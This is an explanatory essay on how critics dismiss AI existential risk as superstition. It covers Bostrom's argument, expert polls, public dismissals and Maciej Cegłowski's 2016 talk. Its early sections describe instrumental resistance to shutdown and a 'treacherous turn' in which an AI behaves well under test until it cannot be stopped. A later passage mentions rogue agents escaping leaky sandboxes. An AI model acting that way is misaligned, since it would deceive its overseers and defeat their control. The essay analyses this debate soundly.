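# Dismissing AI Existential Risk as Superstition: How the Critiques Are Argued and What They Answer

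## What is the argument, and what would make it a superstition?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The best-known statement of the case is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Many public critics have since called the fear silly, religious, cult-like or superstitious. Whether that charge is fair depends on what Bostrom argued and what the critics mean by "superstition".

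### Bostrom's argument in five steps

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) is about superintelligence, which he defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not meet this definition, however well it plays.

1. Machines may come to surpass human beings in general intelligence.
2. The last part of the climb may be fast, because a machine that is good at designing machines can improve its own design. The first system to get there may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop it.
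3. Goals do not improve with intelligence (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Most goals give a capable system reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. A superintelligence with a badly specified goal could therefore destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing it.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer whose 2016 talk ridiculed the argument, restated much the same premises before he attacked them.

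Bostrom cites the human brain as evidence that such machines are possible. Evolution produced general intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers should in principle be able to produce it too. He does not infer a date from this. At best, he writes, the example of evolution puts an upper limit on how hard the task is, and that limit could be far above what engineers can now do.

The idea of a fast climb comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

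Bostrom turned this into a simple formula. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, gives the formula in words:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system becomes more capable. If the difficulty then stays the same, the rate of improvement is proportional to the system's current level, and growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in step with the effort, the rate stays constant and no explosion occurs. The formula allows both outcomes, and the disagreement is about how the difficulty changes.

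The two claims about goals are more abstract, and Bostrom (2012) sets them out with their caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Because that skill can serve any purpose, the orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, not which would be easy to build. It is compatible with moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them to act, because a machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

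The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. If a system has a goal that lies in the future, the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system is still running to work on it. Shutdown is therefore an obstacle whatever the goal is, even if the system does not value its own survival. However, expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily exploit new resources or that faces rivals of similar strength.

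The last step of the argument concerns human beings, who might threaten the system's plans, are made of useful atoms, and depend on resources that the system could put to other uses. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, meaning the outcome to fear if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

### The paperclip maximiser

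The standard illustration of the argument is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom (2003) used paperclip-making in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an example of an entirely arbitrary goal. In the 2014 version, designers give an AI that manages a factory the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI becomes superintelligent and converts the Earth, and then more and more of the observable universe, into paperclips.

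The paperclip maximizer is an illustration, not a forecast. According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the goal was suitable because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The reader therefore cannot blame the disaster on a wicked aim. Bostrom also wanted to correct the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a kind of human being. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported his complaint that people imagine a particularly clever maths nerd.

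An obvious reply is to give the machine a modest target, and Bostrom works through several. Suppose the goal is to make at least one million paperclips. After making them, the machine can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its count might be wrong or its memories false. If another batch would lower the probability of failure even slightly, and nothing in the goal counts against further activity, then continuing scores higher than stopping. If the goal is exactly one million, the machine stops making paperclips but keeps recounting them, using more and more computing equipment.

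Bostrom grants that a differently built motivation system, or a goal that penalised large effects on the world, might avoid the result. But he claims that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have found a safe goal than to find one.

### Hedges, and what the argument leaves out

The argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or malicious. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a system would have any experience, and a "goal" here can simply be the outcome that a system's choices steer towards. He writes that there is no reason to expect a typical AI to be moved by love, hate or pride, because engineers would need considerable deliberate effort to recreate such feelings. In an interview that autumn, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) said that most of the dangerous goals are not evil in themselves and that the danger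 comes from the sub-goals they produce.

He also hedges. In the preface he warns that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but adds that ignoring the subject for now, the usual alternative, seems to him worse. He says his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. The surveys he cites gave a combined median estimate of a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and he thought these figures gave too little weight to late dates. Immediately after laying out the core of the case, he says it has "some loose ends".

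But the hedging is uneven. The surveyed experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of human-level machines and 75% within thirty years. Bostrom thought an early arrival more likely than they did. In the interview he said, with little qualification, that most final goals would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. People who know the argument only from such interviews have heard a bolder version than the one in the book.

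### Two senses of "superstition"

The word "superstition" has an evidential sense and a psychological one. In the evidential sense, it is a belief that people hold without evidence or without any causal mechanism, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Nobody can explain how the glass would affect later events, and no record shows that it does. In the psychological sense, it is a belief that comes from fear or religious longing. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. A hotel owner may leave out the thirteenth floor from custom rather than fear, and a patient may be terrified of infection even though there is good evidence that germs cause disease.

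Bostrom's argument offers a causal mechanism for each step, so the evidential charge has to focus on a lack of evidence. El Louadi (2025) made that charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reporting no instance of sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment (a fatal mismatch between a system's goals and human interests) in the record from 2023 to November 2025. The charge needs checking again as systems change. A long absence of self-improving machines is a reason to doubt an early intelligence explosion, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do if someone built one.

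The evidential charge is stronger against Bostrom's account of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation helps it gain freedom of action, and openly pursues its own goal only once nobody can stop it. If an AI could do this, safe and dangerous systems would both behave well under test. A critic may fairly object that a belief which no amount of good behaviour could weaken has something in common with belief in omens. Bostrom does give a reason for discounting this kind of evidence, and he and his critics can still look to other kinds, such as whether AI systems hold stable goals at all and how quickly they improve. But the objection would be fair against anyone who took each well-behaved system as a further sign of danger.

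The psychological charge needs evidence about the believers, and the early texts contain some on both sides. Good's paper opens without dread, claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early (the first extract in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). In his 2003 paper Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". By 2014 he was avoiding the word "singularity", a popular name for the expected leap in machine intelligence, partly because it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura, suggesting a movement awaiting the world's transformation. But Bostrom also expressed hope in the 2003 paper that superintelligence could end disease, poverty and ageing, the sort of longing critics have in mind. Evidence about Good's or Bostrom's motives also would not show what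 motivates their readers.

### Refuting, debunking and mocking

Someone who calls the fear a superstition may be doing one of three quite different things, or several at once.

Refuting the argument means showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, disputes the fast climb in intelligence. He says "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it, and he sees no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world. If he is right, the argument gives no good reason to expect a single unstoppable machine. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) challenged the reasoning as a whole and concluded that it is "not sound", which means that it has a false premise or a gap in its logic.

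Brundage's review is a good example of disagreement at this level. It cites Hanson alongside the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology speeds its progress, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that complexity might limit machines as it limits human minds. (Bengio later became one of the most prominent people to warn of the risk.) Brundage accepted that Bostrom's book "hardly settles" the question of speed and found it thin on practical policy, but he still judged that Bostrom had shown the risk to be worth serious research. He was less patient with newspaper pieces that claimed to debunk the worry by listing the limitations of current AI, which Bostrom had never denied.

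Philosophers use "debunk" more narrowly than those newspapers do. To debunk a belief, in their sense, is to argue that it is unjustified because what causes people to hold it has nothing to do with its truth. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, an anniversary article on the book, makes a debunking argument. It argues that human beings instinctively project their own minds onto other things, which is why hunter-gatherers attributed the weather to spirits and why people credit computer programs with desires and intentions. On this account, the fear of a machine with a will of its own comes from an old mental habit that would operate whether or not such a machine were possible.

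This comes close to an accusation of superstition in both senses, but Bostrom had himself warned since 2003 that treating machines as human often leads to error. The paperclip maximiser is frightening because it is so unlike a person. The Quillette article concedes that the argument needs neither hatred nor feelings. Projection may well explain why some people find the conclusion easy to believe, but that would not count against the reasons Bostrom gave for it.

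Ignoring those reasons would commit the genetic fallacy, which is treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is true or false. Suppose a man thinks a bridge is unsafe because a fortune-teller told him so. A debunker can rightly say that he has no good reason to think it. But the bridge may still be cracked, and if an engineer has found the crack, the fortune-teller no longer matters. A debunking argument avoids the fallacy if it concludes only that a belief lacks support and the believer has no independent reasons for it. Bostrom did offer reasons, so a debunker has to show that the same bias produced them and makes them untrustworthy, or else examine them on their merits, which is refutation rather than debunking.

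The same article also mocks the claim, calling ChatGPT "a zombie librarian", useful but no threat to anyone's existence. The phrase makes the danger sound absurd, but on its own it gives no reason to think the danger isn't real. The writer also argues that values depend on feeling, so a machine without feeling could not value novelty or make genuine discoveries. If that were true, Bostrom's argument would fail at its first step, because a machine incapable of discovery would not surpass people in virtually all domains. Unlike the joke, this claim can be tested against evidence of what machines have discovered.

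## Who has dismissed the worry, and in what words?

The mockery is older than Bostrom's book, and its first targets were people who looked forward to superhuman machines. In March 1995 the British newspaper *The Observer* ran a cover story on the Extropians, who hoped for immortality and a new life after "uploading" their minds. In the story, *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) introduced them as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

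The best-known joke compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some Protestants believe God will take the faithful up to heaven. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* credits the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). MacLeod may not have invented it, since the novelist Charles Stross recalled in an online discussion, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere. Stross had just co-written a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, but he described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought mind uploading would be kind of cool. Among science-fiction writers, the joke was partly affectionate. It also reached technology investors. Red Herring (1999) opened a review of a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec with an account of Rapture novels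 and bumper stickers.

The comparison suited these early targets, some of whom did expect something like heaven. It suits Bostrom's argument less well, because his paperclip maximiser example includes no promise of salvation.

Specialists expressed their doubts more soberly. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. In its report, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about this and about large-scale loss of control. It attributed these "radical views" to futurists and science-fiction authors.

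### Killer robots and the population of Mars

After Bostrom's book came out in 2014, reporters began asking working engineers about the danger. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown. He said the hype distracted from the threat to jobs, such as those of America's 3.5 million truck drivers.

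Later that month Ng made the remark that people still quote, which Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives in full. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, people might have colonised Mars and might be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

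The version that circulates is shorter. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng said at a conference in March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He used nearly the same sentence in a 2017 talk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). The short version leaves out his reason, so a claim about how researchers should spend their time sounds like mockery of people who worry about AI.

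Other researchers shared Ng's view that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for an unknown kind of machine to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes him, along with a reply to Ng that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. According to the reply, a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already argued that preparation would probably take several decades, so a distant danger could still call for early work.

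These replies show that the danger being far off is not by itself a reason to wait, but not that early work would succeed, which Ng and Littman doubted. But Ng's evidence that the danger is far off is now out of date. He observed that translation programs had processed more text than any person could read and still translated far worse than people. Such programs now translate very well, although they still need much more text than a human learner.

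Ng also stressed that intelligent software was not about to become sentient. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point in a remark that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy take from Wikipedia. He thought the worry came from confusing real advances in one aspect of AI with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". Bostrom's argument requires a machine that pursues goals, whether or not it is sentient, so only "volitional" in Brooks's remark is relevant to it.

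### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire in 2016 that the notion of existential risk "just has no foundation", and he tried to settle the matter with data. Bostrom had used surveys to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. Etzioni objected that some respondents were merely people at a conference in Greece or members of a Greek AI society, and he wanted to hear from leading researchers instead.

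In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant and sustained contributions to the field. The only question, which followed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) answered. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, and the numbers of fellows are calculated from them.

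| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and wrote that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Its subtitle said that few of those who should really know believed in the threat, but the survey had no question about a threat. The text was milder than the headline. In it, Etzioni counted the potential risk of superintelligence among many "valid concerns" and conceded that surveys have limited scientific value. The magazine later used a softer headline, which said that most experts thought AI was less of a threat than readers might suppose.

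BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* summed up the experts' view as "Not much". It also repeated an anonymous fellow's comment that Bostrom was "a professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, yet he considered the risk serious. They pointed out that Bostrom, too, leaned towards later dates than his surveys gave. They argued that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. They added that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

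They also cited a survey in which Bostrom did ask the 100 most-cited AI researchers about harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But this figure combines outcomes that are merely bad with existential catastrophe, so it doesn't show how many respondents feared extinction.

Etzioni's 2016 poll does support a narrower conclusion, that very few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence before 2041. The 20 who answered "never" could not consistently fear it. The answers of the 54 who expected it after 2041 don't show whether they feared it.

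Etzioni apologised in November 2016 for printing the Trump comparison, but he still held that data should decide the question. He later named developments that would make him worry, which few critics have done. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post summarising his article, these "canaries" included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. In 2016 he had also cited programs' failure to score above 60% on eighth-grade science tests, which current systems pass easily.

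### Shermer's evil machine

By 2017 the dispute had moved well beyond laboratories. *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017) listed Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and the AI researcher Pedro Domingos among those who thought the alarm was unfounded. Michael Shermer, founding publisher of *Skeptic*, then argued in the magazine that AI is not an existential threat. Torres (2017) answered him with *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about man-made dangers to humanity.

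Shermer traced most "AI doomsday prophecies" to a false analogy between humans and computers. He wrote that an evil superintelligence would have to be vengeful and competitive, and he suspected that "the mostly male writers who concoct such dystopias" were projecting these traits onto AI. He also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI without feelings could not want anything.

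Torres, like Bostrom, warned against treating machines as human, and offered two comparisons. Builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and a bulldozer can wreck a city without having feelings if someone wedges its throttle open with a shoe. These examples answer the point about evil by showing harm without malice. They are less useful for showing that a machine could plan and resist, since a bulldozer does neither.

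One of Shermer's better objections was that progress would be gradual, leaving people time to see a superintelligence coming. Torres replied with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but admitted that no one knows how probable one is. Yampolskiy quotes another of Shermer's objections, that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of conditions and the failure of any one would prevent the disaster. This is a sound reason to lower an estimate of the risk. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 33%. But a 33% chance of catastrophe would still be enormous, and Shermer's article denied the threat outright.

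### Who changed their minds

In 2023 two of the most respected figures in the field joined the worried side. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the 44 fellows who had signed their replies to Etzioni, left Google in May to speak freely. He had previously thought general AI was decades away. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Yoshua Bengio had not been concerned before but changed his position that year, according to the reference page *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?*. Both signed a one-sentence statement at the end of May that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

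In January, according to Asterisk's *Why Worry?*, the magazine's editors expected to struggle to get outsiders to take the subject seriously. Within months Britain's prime minister was calling AI an "existential risk". Survey results had also begun to differ from Etzioni's. Dorsey, in *Are AI Experts Worried About Its Threat to Humanity?*, cites a 2022 survey in which 82% of researchers who had recently published at two major conferences were concerned about risks from highly advanced AI. Researchers can be concerned about risks without expecting extinction, but the result is hard to reconcile with the headline claim that experts see no threat.

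In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the mathematician Guillaume Lajoie called the danger an illusion that could distract society from present harms. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, also remained a sceptic.

"Doomer" became a common name for people worried about AI risk. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reproduces a post in which LeCun called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, a doomer who nevertheless kept working on human-level AI. LeCun reasoned that Amodei either was dishonest or corrupt or had a "huge superiority complex". He left out a third possibility, that a frightened person might think it safer to build the technology carefully than to leave it to others.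 That reasoning may be wrong or self-serving, but someone could follow it without being dishonest or deranged.

### The Coxon resignation

The largest outburst of both alarm and derision came in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "This is not a marketing stunt" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

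More than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's resignation post within days, by Lichtenberg's figures. A similar post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Lichtenberg cautioned that people often adopt a belief because they keep encountering it, and that this can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore poor evidence for either side.

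The critics disagreed about what sort of mistake Coxon was making. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also defended Coxon against false claims about his career and valued his testimony about what people inside the companies think. The technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026) was harsher. In *Some of All Fears*, he explained his indifference to the warnings by saying "some people are just crazy".

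Sharp then gave reasons unrelated to anyone's sanity. Making biological weapons is difficult, launching nuclear missiles takes several people, and many banks keep offline backup records. Each is a real obstacle to a particular route to disaster. How well such obstacles would hold against a system much more capable than their designers is a separate question, which Sharp mostly answered by pointing to earlier false alarms.

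LeCun, who had by then left Meta to start his own company, told Fortune on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called Amodei "deluded". He also blamed recent incidents of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A leak would explain how an agent got out but not, by itself, why the agent used the opening, which is what worries people who fear misaligned goals.

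Three days later the French newspaper *Libération* published an interview with Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan declined to call superintelligence absurd but said it was "a science-fiction term". He described the young people who resign from AI companies as naive, often without engineering experience, and eager to feel virtuous. He said they claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. That last remark does not fit Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested. This removes one financial motive for exaggerating, though he could still have wanted attention, as Jordan suspected.

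### What the labels imply

These insults differ in what they imply about the people who are worried.

| Label | Examples | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | McClellan: "cult"; MacLeod's character: "the Rapture for nerds" | They believe on faith |
| Mental illness | Sharp: "crazy"; LeCun: "deluded" | Their judgement has failed |
| Science fiction | Jordan: "a science-fiction term" | They mistake a story for a forecast |
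| Childishness | Jordan: "naive" | They lack practical experience |
| Salesmanship | A fellow in Etzioni's poll: "professional scare monger" | They profit from the alarm |

Some of these charges conflict, because a deluded person believes what he says and a cynical salesman does not. Evidence that Coxon was sincere therefore weakens the charge of salesmanship but not the charge of delusion. A critic who makes both charges has to apply them to different people or explain how profit and sincere belief reinforce each other.

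The critics come from different professions and political camps. Ng, LeCun and Jordan build or study AI systems. Shermer and the psychologist Steven Pinker write for the general public about science and reason. The investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 compared people worried about AI risk to a cult, wants AI development to go faster. Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, regards the AI apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates what the companies' products can do and draws attention away from ordinary harms. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at one of Marx's book talks why activists against data centres and activists against extinction have so little to do with each other, and says the audience laughed. Andreessen and Marx would agree on little else, so a single motive such as protecting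 the industry cannot explain all the dismissals.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the risk serious, tried to classify the objections in a 2021 survey. The survey includes insults such as "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "Terminator-like fantasies", but most of it deals with arguments, which he sorts into objections about priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics and bias, with a sixth group for the rest. For example, "too far" is an objection about priorities, and "we can always just turn it off" is a technical one. The scheme is useful because it separates people who think superintelligence is impossible from people who think it is only distant.

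Yampolskiy also tries to explain why sceptics dismiss the risk. He suggests that many have not read the literature, and that AI researchers have careers and stock options to protect, much as tobacco companies had cigarettes to sell. This is a debunking argument aimed at the other side, and it has the same limits, because Ng's salary is not evidence about whether useful safety research was possible in 2015. Yampolskiy's appeal to a "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" is also weak, because people who already take the risk seriously are more likely to join that community.

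In the longer 2023 survey, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish denial, which rejects the danger altogether, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. They then classify the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". Classifying them this way means assuming that every objection is a mistake, including Littman's about the airbags. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are more careful about motives than the first survey was, writing that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

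## How does Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk make its case?

Most of the dismissals described so far are a sentence or two long. In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski spoke on the subject for 45 minutes at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia, and he published the text as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He found the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions", but he explained them at some length before attacking both the reasoning and the people it attracts.

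### The bomb and the burning atmosphere

Cegłowski opens in 1945, with physicists asking whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a legitimate concern and writes out the reaction. Two nitrogen nuclei, forced together hard enough, form magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and release energy:

N14 + N14 → Mg24 + α + 17.7 MeV

If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen react too, the fire would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists correctly calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety.

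The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility as early as 1942, with hydrogen in mind, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). He and two colleagues wrote the formal report in 1946, after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that, at any temperature, the air would lose more energy as radiation than the reactions released. The scientists at the test joked about the danger, but Nuclear Secrecy Blog records that James Conant, one of the officials watching, thought for a moment that it had happened.

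The comparison is good because an intelligence explosion would also be a runaway reaction, in which each round of improvement has to be large enough to set off the next. But the physicists could calculate both the gains and the losses, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Cegłowski attributes the physicists' confidence to laws that were "straightforward and fairly well understood", and near the end of the talk he compares present knowledge of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. If he is right on both points, nobody can calculate a margin of safety for superintelligence. That is a reason to distrust both detailed forecasts of doom and anyone who is sure there is no danger.

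### Six premises and a joke-telling robot

Cegłowski then lists what he thinks people must accept for Bostrom's argument to work:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, although extraordinarily complicated.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, including some far more intelligent than people.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would develop at the speed of electronics, without years of schooling.
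6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself, and could do so again and again.

He presents most of these generously, and a supporter of Bostrom could use his explanation of the third unchanged. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age, he says, might have thought nothing could go faster. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle directly, but it produced people, who built one. In the same way, he says, people might build minds that evolution could never have reached.

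Cegłowski jokes that the sixth premise, that every AI will want to improve itself, is "unabashedly American", and his summary of Bostrom is less accurate here. Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) is a point-by-point reply written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It praises the summary as a whole but corrects this premise, since Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful step towards many goals.

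The list also has a gap. Cegłowski says the six premises together lead to disaster, but a machine that improved itself rapidly and cared about people would satisfy all of them. The argument also needs something like the orthogonality thesis, so that greater intelligence does not bring better goals. The list touches on this only in an aside that an AI's goals "could be very weird", and Cegłowski doesn't name the thesis until he is about to reject it.

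Cegłowski illustrates the conclusion with a robot whose goal is to be funny. At first it tells feeble jokes ("What's grey and can't swim? A castle."). As it improves, it begins to help with its own redesign. One weekend, while the researchers are at home, it rewrites itself repeatedly, and on Monday it greets them with a joke so good that they die laughing. Soon everyone else does too. The robot wittily explains to the last survivors that it doesn't care whether people live, then builds spaceships to find other species to amuse.

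Cegłowski calls this a caricature, which he tells "to vaccinate" his audience. Listeners who have laughed at a weakened version of the argument should be harder to persuade with the full one.

Cegłowski's caricature is closer to Bostrom's argument than it looks. An extract from Bostrom's book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It pleases him with good work until it is intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in his brain's pleasure centres would work better. Like Cegłowski's robot, it does harm by succeeding at a task that sounds harmless. Cegłowski's version is ridiculous because of the fatal joke, which he borrows from a Monty Python sketch and which doesn't follow from any of Bostrom's premises.

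### The objections to the reasoning

Cegłowski offers eleven objections to the argument itself. The table combines two of them, about cats.

| Argument | What Cegłowski says | What it targets | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolly definitions | Nobody can define intelligence, so it may not be a quantity one can maximise | Premise 3 | Doubt about a concept |
| Hawking's cat | Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier | The step from intelligence to control over others | Analogy |
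| The emus | Australian troops with machine guns lost to emus in the 1930s | The same step | Counterexample |
| Slavic pessimism | People can't even build a secure webcam | The hope of designing an AI with safe values | Empirical claim |
| Complex motivations | Complex minds are likely to have complex motives | The orthogonality thesis | Empirical claim |
| Actual AI | Success comes from pouring data into fairly simple networks | Premise 6 | Empirical claim |
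| The roommate | A brilliant roommate did nothing but smoke and play computer games | Premise 6 | Counterexample |
| Brain surgery | Nobody can repeatedly operate on the part of the brain that is good at neurosurgery | Premise 6 | Analogy |
| Childhood | Intelligent creatures need years among others to develop | Premise 5 | Analogy |
| Gilligan's Island | The castaways in a television comedy had a genius with them and still couldn't build a boat | The idea that one mind could outdo a civilisation | Analogy |

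Cegłowski's doubts are about what a thinking machine would want, whether it could keep improving itself, and how much power its intelligence would bring. He does not dispute that a machine could think, and none of these objections is aimed at premises 1, 2 or 4.

Cegłowski argues in stages that intelligence does not guarantee power. Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, had to persuade people to do things for him, as a program on a server would. Einstein had a working body, but he would have needed muscle rather than physics to move an unwilling cat. The Australian army also had numbers and vehicles, and still failed in its campaign against emus. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar point without jokes in a review quoted on a reading-group page, *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had traced humanity's power to a comparatively small increase in brain size. Davis objected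 that a much larger increase came before it and brought no such power, so more intelligence need not mean correspondingly more control.

Gray replied that a program with an internet connection can already trade shares, send email and hire people, so it could simply pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. On the emus, he wrote that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as when people moved from clubbing rats to trapping and poisoning them. These are mostly counter-analogies, and settling the matter takes evidence about what AI systems can do. (Whether each objection succeeds is the subject of the next section.)

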